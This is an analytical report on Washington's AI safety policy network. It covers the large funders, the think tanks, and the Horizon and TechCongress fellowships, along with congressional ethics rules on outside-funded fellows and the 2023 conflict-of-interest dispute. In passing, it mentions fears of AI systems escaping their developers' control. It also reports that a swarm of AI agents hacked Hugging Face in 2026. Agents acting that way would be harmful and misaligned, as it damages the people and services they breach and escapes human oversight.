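# Mapping AI safety's policy network: funders, fellowships, the revolving door and what centrality measures

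## Background: the people, the money and the terms

A policy network consists of the people and organizations concerned with one area of policy, together with the ties among them, such as grants, jobs and placements. The AI safety network in Washington includes a few large funders, several think tanks, programs that place experts in government offices, and the officials and aides who work in those offices. Since 2023, journalists, senators, advocacy groups and researchers have mapped it, usually to find out who influences American AI policy.

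### What "AI safety" means in Washington

Engineers may use "AI safety" for any work that keeps an AI system from doing harm. In Washington the phrase usually refers more narrowly to concern about severe risks from advanced AI, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or systems that escape their developers' control. People who share this concern do not all want the same thing from government. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) found that some new groups were pressing for limits on the development of advanced models and others for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

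Much of the field's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The movement grew up around Oxford and Silicon Valley and worked at first on global poverty, animal welfare and infectious disease. Many of its members later turned to humanity's long-term future, and so to AI. In December 2022 prosecutors charged Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its biggest donors, with fraud, and the label became awkward on Capitol Hill. Daniel Colson, who had once helped run a project to start effective altruist groups at every college, launched the AI Policy Institute in 2023 and, as Matsakis reported, tried to put some distance between himself and the movement. Alexander Berger, who heads the field's largest funder, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the label "definitely has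 a lot of baggage". He added that many of the funder's staff come from outside the movement, though it still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure. A "link to effective altruism" may thus mean a conviction, past membership in a student club or a grant, so a map of the network should distinguish between them.

Researchers who study the harms of AI systems already in use have distrusted the safety groups from the start. Two of them, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, explained why in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). They argued that present systems produce biased decisions, spread misinformation and weaken privacy. Congress has little patience for technology and may legislate only once, so spending time on extinction would take time away from these problems. They also objected to a proposal,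 favored by several safety advocates, to require companies to get a government license to work on advanced AI. Only big companies could afford licenses, they said, and two of the likely winners, OpenAI and Anthropic, had financial and personal links to the main safety funder. The funder's spokesperson answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden those rich companies and spare everyone else. People close to the funder also disagreed with each other about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners."

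Venkatasubramanian called the feared catastrophes "speculative science fiction", a description that fitted 2023 better than it fits 2026. According to Smith, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026, and OpenAI called in a safety group, Redwood Research, to help analyze the breach. The complaint about Congress's limited attention still stands, because it does not depend on the risks being imaginary.

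Opponents of regulation distrust the safety groups for nearly the opposite reason. They think the fears are overstated and expect the rules to hold the industry back. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported in 2024 that IBM and Meta loosely led their campaign, and that the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch took part. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. A year later, he co-chaired the House AI Task Force and wanted to hear what specific harm a law would prevent.

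### Four kinds of actor

The largest funder by far is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. By October 2023, on Matsakis's count, it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the totals for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million. Much of this money pays for laboratory research, so the totals are a poor guide to its policy spending.

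Coefficient Giving's share of the whole field is harder to estimate. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for public grantmaking, lists $409 million from Coefficient in 2025, a broader count that includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. The listed funders together gave about $566 million, which puts Coefficient's share at about 72 percent, or 69 percent using the organization's own lower figure. Some money appears twice in the list because funders give through one another. The forecasts for 2026 would reduce the share to a little over half, mostly because the OpenAI Foundation and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy expect to give far more, but both of those forecasts are uncertain. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) described the organization and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy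 and asked others to join, partly because a policy group's donors affect how Washington receives it. Any map of AI safety grants will therefore have one very large node near its center, whatever the grants achieved.

**Think tanks** write reports, brief officials and send experts to testify. Three recur on the maps: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University; the RAND Corporation, a much older and larger institute that does a lot of government research; and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which specializes in defense and foreign policy. Open Philanthropy launched CSET in January 2019 with $55 million over five years. In 2021 CSET announced another $42 million from Open Philanthropy, which brought its total funding above $100 million. Open Philanthropy's own records instead list $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million in August, but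 the overall total is about the same.

Open Philanthropy explained the first grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It wanted policymakers to have good advice, and it worried that security officials valued technological superiority too much and thought too little about accidents. These reasons do not read like a plan to get AI regulated, and Open Philanthropy listed the chance that CSET might draw "premature regulatory attention" to AI as a risk of the grant. It also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, left. Matheny went to the White House in 2021, and Open Philanthropy still renewed its support that August.

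RAND received its large grants after Matheny became president. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he put it into a technology policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Politico reported another $10 million in May for biosecurity; Open Philanthropy lists a $14 million biosecurity grant to RAND, which may be the same one. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further $10.5 million in October. CNAS also received several grants, including one in 2020 for the work of its researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing. CSET and RAND both say that donors have no control over their conclusions. A donor has little say over any one report when a think tank's president can spend the money freely, but it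 has already exercised judgment in choosing which president to fund.

**Fellowship programs** place people in government offices, and sometimes in think tanks, for a limited term. An outside-funded fellow receives a salary or stipend from an outside organization while working in government, and the host office is the office where the fellow works. The Horizon Institute for Public Service is the program that comes up most often in disputes about AI safety. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first group of fellows. The arrangement predates Horizon, and TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also place technical people in congressional offices, each with its own rules on selection and pay.

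**Government staff** are the people everyone else on the map is trying to reach. Congressional aides draft bills, suggest witnesses, write the questions for hearings and decide which visitors get an appointment. Some work in a member's personal office and others for a committee. In the executive branch, officials write rules and advise the White House. People often move between this group and the others. Before CSET, Matheny ran the research agency of the US intelligence services. By 2021, former CSET employees were working at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress. Berger told Smith that the experts philanthropy supports now are "the kinds of people who could then get hired by the regulators". The same person may therefore belong under think tanks on a 2020 map and under government on a 2022 map.

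### Why Congress is short of technical staff

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency that studied scientific questions at the request of committees. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw it, and over two decades it produced some 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defense. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994 on a promise to shrink government, Congress stopped funding the agency, which closed in 1995. The House also cut its committee staff by about a third that year. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since built up a technology assessment team, but its analysts do not work in members' offices or draft their bills.

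Other causes are more ordinary. A member of the House may employ only eighteen permanent staff, who handle constituents' problems and every subject the House votes on. One aide may cover technology, health and trade. Someone who understands machine learning well enough to judge a bill on it can earn several times as much at a company.

An office short of technical staff has good reason to accept a fellow whom somebody else pays, or a free briefing from a think tank. According to Politico's 2023 article, supporters and critics of the safety network both attribute its growth largely to this shortage. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that offices should have permanent experts, in part so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, and hoped that programs like Horizon would one day be unnecessary. The shortage also makes any map of the network harder to interpret, because the line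 representing a fellow in a Senate office looks the same whether a funder wanted a presence in the Senate, the office badly needed help, or both.

### Nodes, ties and a network of three

A node is a person or organization on the map, and a tie is a recorded relation between two nodes. For example, Open Philanthropy paid for Horizon's first fellows, which ties those two organizations. A Horizon fellow worked on AI in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who worked on AI legislation in 2023, which ties Horizon to his office. No grant or placement directly connects Open Philanthropy to Heinrich's office, so the three nodes form a chain with Horizon in the middle.

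This small network shows that the funder is two steps from Heinrich's office, a connection that neither record contains alone. Horizon ranks highest on centrality, a measure of how prominent a node's position is, because it has two ties and the others have one each. But that rank depends on which nodes are included. If the map added the senator's committee colleagues, home-state employers and the lobbyists who visit, Heinrich's office would become the hub and Horizon would be one contact among dozens. Money passed along the first tie and a person's labor along the second, but it takes a further assumption to conclude that the funder's wishes passed along both. Zwetsloot denied that the program pursued particular policy goals, and Heinrich's spokesperson said the fellow always worked under senior aides. Both had an interest in saying so, and the map doesn't show whether they were right.

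### Access and influence

Access is contact with policymakers, such as a meeting, testimony at a hearing or a job in their office. It leaves traces in calendars, witness lists and staff directories. Influence is a change in what policymakers do that would not have happened without a particular person or group. Nobody can look that up, because it depends on a comparison with what policymakers would have done otherwise.

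The licensing proposal of 2023 shows the gap between access and influence. In April of that year Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations, and said that about 40 congressional staffers of both parties had already received it. Most researchers never get that much access. By September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had put licensing into their framework for an AI law. The order of events suggests that Alstott influenced them, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also urged licensing on Congress in May, at a hearing Blumenthal chaired, and the senators may already have been leaning that way. To credit Alstott, one would want to know whether their aides were among the 40, and whether the framework follows his plan where it differs from Altman's. Even then, he would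 have influenced only a proposal, since the framework did not become law in that Congress.

Alstott also testified to a Senate panel that September. Senator Mitt Romney said that this and other testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His wording suggests that he had made up his mind before the hearing.

Influence can also occur without recorded access. An aide may copy a definition into a bill from a report by someone the office has never met, and no map of grants and jobs will show the connection. A missing tie is therefore weak evidence that an actor had no effect. The public dispute is about a harder question, whether a dense map of ties shows that a group shaped policy or only that it was well placed to try.

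## How outside-funded fellows are placed in Congress and federal agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service took applications for its 2027 fellowships until August 30, 2026. Most of the people it picks will start work in Washington the following summer. In between, Horizon, the fellows and the host offices each make decisions that the others cannot make. A funder that wanted something in return for its money would have to influence one of those decisions.

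### From application to exit

Horizon's call for the 2027 cohort appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. Applicants choose a track in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. They answer written questions, give references, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. Horizon wants people who know AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology, but does not ask for policy experience. Its staff decide whom to admit before host offices get involved.

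A funder could gain the most influence, and leave the least trace, when applicants are screened. A Senate office can turn down every Horizon fellow it interviews, but it cannot interview the applicants Horizon rejected. If the selectors slightly preferred people who worry about catastrophic risk, the fellows as a group would lean that way, even if every office chose freely and nobody gave any fellow instructions.

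Horizon's director, Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it works independently of its donors and refuses money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to bring about specific policy outcomes. Horizon also denies screening applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a critical account from 2025. A person close to the institute told the newspaper that fellows disagree about effective altruism and about export controls on chips, and some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. The essays are better evidence than the denials because anyone can read them. They rule out a strict ideological filter, but the people who hear about the program and apply could still lean somewhat toward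 one view.

Open Philanthropy both incubated and funded the program for the 2022 cohort because Zwetsloot had no nonprofit of his own at the time. He called the relationship "really hands-off" and said he ran the project independently. The separation between program and funder therefore depended on how the two sides behaved. Later cohorts also have a separate organization and a written fundraising policy between them and the donors.

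Even a funder with no preference among applicants influences which expertise Congress gains, because it chooses the subject. Money for AI and biotechnology fellows gives Congress more people who understand those fields, but not other fields, such as water rights. An office with an AI fellow can take on an AI bill it would otherwise have left to someone else.

Training comes next. Horizon's lasts about ten weeks, part-time and mostly online, and ends with a weekend in Washington. Its fellows learn how the government works, practice writing memos, and meet dozens of people who work on technology policy. TechCongress brings its fellows to Washington for three weeks in January. In the 2026 course, they learned to plan a hearing, toured the Congressional Research Service, and heard former fellows explain their work on algorithmic accountability and data privacy (TechCongress, 2026). Program staff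 choose the speakers, and their choice matters even if no speaker argues for anything, because a fellow who later needs a witness for a hearing will probably start with the experts they have met.

Host offices first have a say during **matching**. Horizon fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a host. TechCongress emails its fellows' names and biographies to House and Senate offices and invites staff to meet them at an event on Capitol Hill. According to TechCongress' *How to host a fellow*, an office follows its own hiring procedure and does not need approval from the program or any House or Senate authority to make an offer. A program cannot force an office to take a fellow, but it can influence the match by telling one fellow about a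 committee's vacancy before it tells the others.

The fellowship program pays the fellow's salary. For 2027, Horizon offers a base salary of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows, and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, plus $17,000 each in place of benefits. Junior fellows may go only to think tanks, and the senior level is a new category for people with twelve or more years of experience. In 2023, most fellows received $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. That will be harder to avoid at the senior level. TechCongress also pays its fellows in full, and tells offices that ethics rules forbid them to add to the stipend.

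The host organization supervises the fellow. Horizon says the host fully directs its fellows' work, and TechCongress does not ask supervisors to check in during the year. Both programs stay in touch with their fellows, for example through Horizon's occasional career guidance and TechCongress's support and networking. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, was stricter when it ran a congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019. Tim Stretton, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, told a House committee that POGO had limited its conversations with fellows to pay, personnel matters and administration. Horizon's career guidance would probably break that rule. Stretton called the rule and POGO's other precautions "the gold standard".

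**Exit** comes after one year for most Horizon fellows, or after two if they renew. At this stage a funder has some leverage even without contacting fellows, because they need new jobs and many AI policy jobs are at organizations the funder also supports. A fellow who knows this might avoid offending those organizations. This leverage weakens when the host office offers the fellow a job, as many do.

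### How the programs compare

Other programs divide these decisions differently. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run congressional fellowships since 1973, largely through more than thirty partner organizations. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* explains that each partner selects and pays its own fellows, and that AAAS helps them find an office. A society of nuclear engineers can therefore choose the nuclear engineer who goes to the Senate energy committee. Horizon combines applicants and donors in a single program, which puts some distance between any one donor and any one fellow. AAAS's partners lack that separation, which became more contentious when technology companies later began backing an AAAS group for AI.

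Two newer fellowships do not place people in government offices, so the objection that a donor is paying for public work does not apply to them. GovAI, a research organization that studies how to govern AI, ran a summer program in Washington from June to August 2026. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents sixteen people who carried out research projects under expert supervision. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy nonprofit, runs a fellowship in which people write detailed policy proposals on AI safety. It drew 3,700 applicants, according to FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). FAS openly wants its fellows to produce policy, whereas Horizon says it has no policy aim. A network map that drew the same link for both programs' fellows would not distinguish FAS fellows, who advocate from outside the government, from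 Horizon fellows, who work inside it as aides.

| Program | Money | Who selects | Who makes the match | Fellows | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Good Ventures, donor-advised funds, smaller donors | Horizon | Fellow and host, with coaching from Horizon | More than 100, past and present | Over 90% of alumni in full-time policy or government jobs |
| TechCongress | TechCongress, whose donors include Horizon | TechCongress | Fellow and host, with introductions from TechCongress | 16 in 2026; over 130 in all | 35 became full-time congressional staff |
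| AAAS partner organizations | Each partner pays its own fellows | The partner | Fellow and host, with help from AAAS | 26 in the Senate in 2017–2018 | — |
| GovAI summer program | — | GovAI | No government host | 16 in 2026 | — |
| FAS policy fellowship | — | FAS | No government host | 3,700 applicants in 2026 | — |

The last column can't be used to rank the programs because they count different outcomes. TechCongress counts only fellows who became full-time congressional staff, about 27 percent, while Horizon counts every full-time job in "policy and government", which would include a job at a think tank. Horizon's share has also fallen slightly as the program has grown. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an earlier assessment by Founders Pledge, a group that advises donors, reported that Horizon had placed more than fifty fellows and that everyone who had finished was still in policy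 or public service. Since Horizon looks for people who want such careers, some would have entered government without it.

Horizon also places fellows with both parties. In 2025, the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows who had gone to Republican congressional offices and six who had gone to Democratic ones. These fifteen are a small share of Horizon's fellows, because most go to agencies or think tanks. TechCongress promises an equal split between the parties each year. Its *January 2026 congressional innovation fellows* lists six fellows with Republicans, eight with Democrats, one on the House Appropriations Committee with no party given, and one with no host. The split is even only if the last two both went to Republicans.

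These figures are evidence against the idea that either program serves one party. They are much weaker evidence about whether the programs favor particular policies, since a funder worried about AI would want allies in both parties, and any AI law will probably need votes from both. The numbers also depend on the hosts' choices. A program that sent every fellow's biography to every office could still have an uneven split if one party's offices made more offers.

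The programs are also less separate than they look in the table. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile on a site that collects grant data, lists grants from Horizon of $544,000 to FAS, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Horizon therefore runs a fellowship program and also funds three comparable organizations. Some of the money may have passed from Good Ventures through Horizon and TechCongress to a fellow whom most records would list only as a TechCongress fellow. Horizon fellows also joined TechCongress fellows at events that TechCongress photographed in January 2026.

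### The route into federal agencies

A federal agency can temporarily bring in someone from outside through an IPA assignment, named for the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The act lets federal, state and local governments exchange staff with each other and with universities and certain other organizations. With the employee's consent, the head of the agency can arrange an assignment of up to two years and extend it by up to two more. Like a senator, the agency can refuse any candidate, so a funder cannot place someone there without its agreement.

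The act also limits who can lend staff. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* requires that one of a lending nonprofit's principal functions be providing professional advisory, research, educational or development services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Federally funded research centers qualify separately. Companies are not on the list, and a foundation that mainly makes grants would have trouble qualifying, so a philanthropist who wants to pay for a post in an agency will usually need an intermediary that takes the money and employs or supports the person.

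The best-known example from before the AI safety disputes involved Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Politico reported in March 2022 that his philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salaries of two employees of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. That December it reported that Schmidt Futures was also helping to pay for more than two dozen posts across the Biden administration through the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A map showing only which organization placed these officials would link them to FAS and omit Schmidt. The example also shows that a donor with large interests in the technology industry could help fund government staff in this way.

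The same act allows assignments to a "Federal agency", which it defines as an executive agency, a military department, a court or one of several named bodies. Some of those bodies serve Congress, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the long-closed Office of Technology Assessment, but the list does not include the House, the Senate, members' offices or committees. The statute therefore does not support the Washington Examiner's description of it as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress as well as in the administration, or Politico's earlier statement, in 2023, that it covers Capitol Hill.

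The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch to the list. But a senator's personal office has little in common with the Botanic Garden or the Government Publishing Office, which are both on it, and House and Senate guidance treats fellows differently. The newspapers were therefore right about agencies but wrong about congressional offices. A Senate office doesn't need to sign an IPA agreement to host a fellow, so a researcher looking for one may not find it.

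### The route into Congress

The House and Senate both forbid "unofficial office accounts", meaning private support for a member's official work. The ban covers services as well as cash. In 1977 a House committee found "no logical distinction" between donated money and donated labor. By that reasoning, the work of an aide paid by an outside party is an illegal gift. An exception for education permits outside-funded fellows.

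In the Senate, a fellowship is acceptable if it mainly benefits the fellow's education. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the supervising senator decides whether it does or whether it mainly serves to get the office's work done. The senator is therefore judging an arrangement that gives their own office free help. A fellow who works full-time for more than ninety days must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The supervising senator must also report who is paying the fellow, though offices often neglect to do so.

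The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) also requires that the program not give special interest groups an undue advantage. Members may choose their own fellows, but they may not raise money for a program that sends fellows to their offices. The manual defines a fellow as someone in "an established mid-career education program" who keeps drawing a salary from a sponsoring employer. This definition fits an engineer lent by a company for a year better than it fits a Horizon fellow, who may have left a job to join and whom Horizon pays only during the placement. However, one of the manual's examples allows a visiting fellow to live on a stipend from an educational program.

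The educational exception is hard to reconcile with the reason offices want fellows. Horizon expects its senior fellows to lead "workstreams" and advise senior decision-makers. TechCongress tells offices that its fellows will serve as technology policy advisers. It will not send fellows to the same office two years running, because fellows are not supposed to replace a full-time employee. An engineer certainly learns something from a year of drafting memos for a senator, but it is hard to see why Horizon would pay $190,000 or more to someone with twelve years' experience if learning were the main purpose.

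Enforcement is weak in the House. The House Ethics Committee concedes that its rules technically cannot be enforced against people who are not House employees, and it advises members to obtain a promise of good conduct from each fellow. The member may have to answer for what a fellow does in the member's name. The past cases described in the manual involved volunteers and informal advisers, and none involved a fellow from an established program. In one case, an outside organization's paid employee regularly advised Representative Newt Gingrich on urban issues and often attended official meetings. Investigators warned members to be careful about outside help but did not charge Gingrich over it.

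### What counts as a philanthropy's interest

The most important restriction on fellows is that they may not work on their sponsor's interests. In the House, an office should not give a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor, apart from what the fellow learns. The manual gives the example of a scientist whose employer, a drug company, pays her salary while she works for the House Science Committee. She may take the post if she avoids legislation that will directly benefit the company. The example is looser than the rule, which also covers indirect benefits.

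The Senate's guidance contains two versions of a rule that forbids fellows to work on issues related to their funder's interest, and neither defines "interest". One version applies to a fellow whose pay or expenses come primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry". The other applies whenever an outside entity funds the program, so it covers programs with many donors, which the first might not. Fellows must also avoid even the appearance of a conflict with their duties to the Senate.

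A conflict of interest is usually clear when a company pays the fellow, but harder to identify when a professional society does. Stretton told the House committee that a fellow has a clear conflict when working on a bill that would directly fund the company paying the fellow's salary, or its industry. He also noted that the Senate's ethics manual requires a case-by-case analysis. In 2016 the American Nuclear Society paid Benjamin Reinke $60,000 as a fellow on the Senate energy committee, where he worked on a large energy bill. The society endorsed the bill after the Senate added an amendment on nuclear energy. POGO found at least the appearance of a major conflict, though it could not tell which sections Reinke had worked on. The society described its relationship with its fellows as "arms-length". It did not sell reactors, but it had published positions on nuclear policy, lobbied for related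 legislation, and represented people whose livelihoods depended on the industry.

A philanthropy may have policy positions but no financial stake. Good Ventures does not sell AI systems or bid for federal contracts, so if "interest" means money, a fellow it ultimately pays can work on almost anything. Even then, a problem could arise, since critics have pointed to financial ties between the main safety funder and AI companies. If "interest" means the donor's goals, the rule becomes very broad. A donor who wants AI to be safe has an interest in every serious AI bill, so a fellow taken on for AI expertise could not work on AI at all.

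POGO's program suggests how a sponsor that advocates for a cause might comply with the rule. It made fellows agree to avoid any issue that would benefit POGO directly or indirectly, and Stretton reported that this caused no undue burden. But POGO exists to promote oversight of government, and its two fellows in 2018 worked for House committees, where oversight is part of the job, so the agreement could hardly have covered everything POGO cares about. It makes more sense as a ban on helping POGO as an organization, through its funding, access or standing. On that reading, a Horizon fellow could draft an AI bill but should not work on one that funds technology fellowships.

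A more demanding test would ask whether the sponsor, or someone it funds, had taken a position on the measure. This would flag a fellow working on a licensing bill in 2023, when people at institutions with Open Philanthropy money were arguing for licensing. It would not flag a fellow helping the health department run a program of free Covid tests, as one of Horizon's first fellows did. But it would also flag much ordinary work. According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon's published profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentions work "supporting export controls". Many effective altruists favor those controls, and so do many national security hawks outside the movement. The more groups a funder supports, the more bills someone it funds will have taken a position on, so the test would disqualify a very large funder's fellows from nearly the whole field.

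Senators also have to decide whose interest to examine. Horizon employs the fellow and takes no policy positions, so a senator who considers only Horizon will find little to worry about. The Senate's narrower wording seems to require a look at Horizon's funders, because it depends on whether one individual or company is the primary source of the money. For the 2022 cohort, most of the money fairly clearly came from Moskovitz and Tuna, through Open Philanthropy. The primary source has since become harder to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from eleven funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, or about 39 percent. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages accounts for wealthy donors and passes on their gifts under its own name,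 so a senator could not tell from the funders' names whether one person had supplied more than half of the money.

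## The 2023 reports on funder-backed fellows and the dispute they began

On October 13, 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which raised the old question of whose interests a fellow may serve, this time about Horizon. The article named congressional offices that had Horizon fellows and traced the fellows' pay to Open Philanthropy, and through it to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A senator's investigation and several newspaper reports have since built on the article, and some of them repeated its inferences as if Bordelon had documented them.

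### The offices, the money and the 2022 document

Bordelon counted more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each of them had a Horizon fellow. Senator Blumenthal, who had just proposed AI licensing, also had one, as did two committees with a large role in writing AI rules. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Nobody disputed the placements, and many were listed on Horizon's website. Bordelon also asked the host offices what the fellows did.

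| Host office | Fellow's field | The office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich (D) | AI | Senior aides supervise the fellow, and the senator decides policy |
| Senator Mike Rounds (R) | AI | No answer |
| Senator Todd Young (R) | Biosecurity | The fellow has "limited involvement in AI policymaking" |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal (D) | AI; came directly from OpenAI | The senator makes his own decisions; no comment on whether the fellow worked on licensing |
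| House Science Committee | AI | Policy staff direct the fellow's work on the committee's priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired the fellow |

Six offices are few in a Congress of 535 voting members, but these six had more to do with AI bills than almost any others. Critics inferred that the placements were planned. The pattern fits equally well with fellows going where they were wanted, since offices that work on AI are the most likely to want an AI fellow. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not direct anyone to a particular office.

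The offices had reason to play down what their fellows did, but some of their answers are specific enough to be useful evidence. According to those answers, Young's fellow was working mainly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce fellow was working on a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories and research, including some AI research. Bordelon had thinner evidence that fellows took a direct part in AI legislation. Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that fellows would be "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues", and photographs showed at least two of them, from the Rounds and Heinrich offices, at a closed Senate forum on AI that September. The web page described the job in general and the photographs prove only attendance, so neither connects a fellow to any line of a bill.

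An Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 was the most awkward one for Horizon. In it, the funder said it would consider applicants who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks" and its concern with technology's long-term effects. It also welcomed "ideological diversity" and asked for no particular worldview. Zwetsloot told Politico that the program did not screen for belief in long-term AI risks, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that the funder had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. The document does not strictly contradict Zwetsloot, because a program can invite people with a certain interest and still admit others, but it does show that the funder had a kind of applicant in mind at the start. By October 2023 the wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

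Bordelon also asked how much of Horizon's money still came from its first patron. Zwetsloot said that Horizon now operated independently but did not answer the question, and Levine would only confirm the initial grant of nearly $3 million because the total was "in flux". Much of the answer has since appeared in tax filings. In the figures that Grantable collected, all $11.8 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, dates from 2023, and all other recorded grants from that year total less than $400,000. Such filings leave out direct gifts from individuals, but among institutional donors, Good Ventures supplied nearly all the money in the year that Zwetsloot called Horizon independent. Horizon may well have run its own affairs on that money, but the article's readers would still have wanted to know how much there was.

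### Conflict of interest and concealment

The conflict-of-interest charge depends on Open Philanthropy's ties to two AI companies, which differed. In 2016 Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz founded and ran. A year later Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and by 2023 Asana and OpenAI shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo. Levine pointed out that the $30 million was a grant for safety research and bought no shares. On this record, Moskovitz had no stake in OpenAI, although Altman had one in Asana.

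Anthropic had much closer ties to Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He had once shared a home with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2023 Jason Matheny of RAND joined Anthropic's five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust.

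Stretton, of POGO, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft bills or brief lawmakers where their backers might gain. Levine replied that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funder or its grantees, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment back into philanthropy, and said he had invested for the same reason he gave grants, to make advanced AI safer.

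These replies address motive, but a conflict of interest does not depend on motive. Even a fair-minded judge should not hear the case of a company in which they own shares. In October 2023 Moskovitz owned part of a company that any serious AI law would regulate, and his money was paying people who worked on AI in the Senate. The published evidence supports the charge that the funder had a conflict of interest, but it is weaker against the fellows. Bordelon did not report that any of them held shares in an AI company or took instructions from Open Philanthropy, and the funder's interest could influence them only through Horizon and then a supervisor in the host office. Whether the arrangement broke a congressional rule depends on what "interest" means in the ethics guidance, which neither chamber has settled.

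Stretton also made a larger claim, which Bordelon quoted as "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress". Politico supplied the word "industry". Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI, but the article gives no instance of an AI company choosing, paying or directing a Horizon fellow, and a philanthropist who holds shares in one company is not the industry. The Washington Examiner reprinted the quotation in 2025, again applying it to Horizon.

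David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected instead that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where they came from. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying group, supplying offices with foreign policy experts through an ostensibly independent foundation. The comparison is fair about appearances but goes too far as a charge of concealment, because Open Philanthropy described the fellowship on its own website and Horizon published its fellows' biographies, including the one that mentioned OpenAI. Skaggs's demand for full disclosure was easier to defend, since both organizations had just refused to say how much money was involved.

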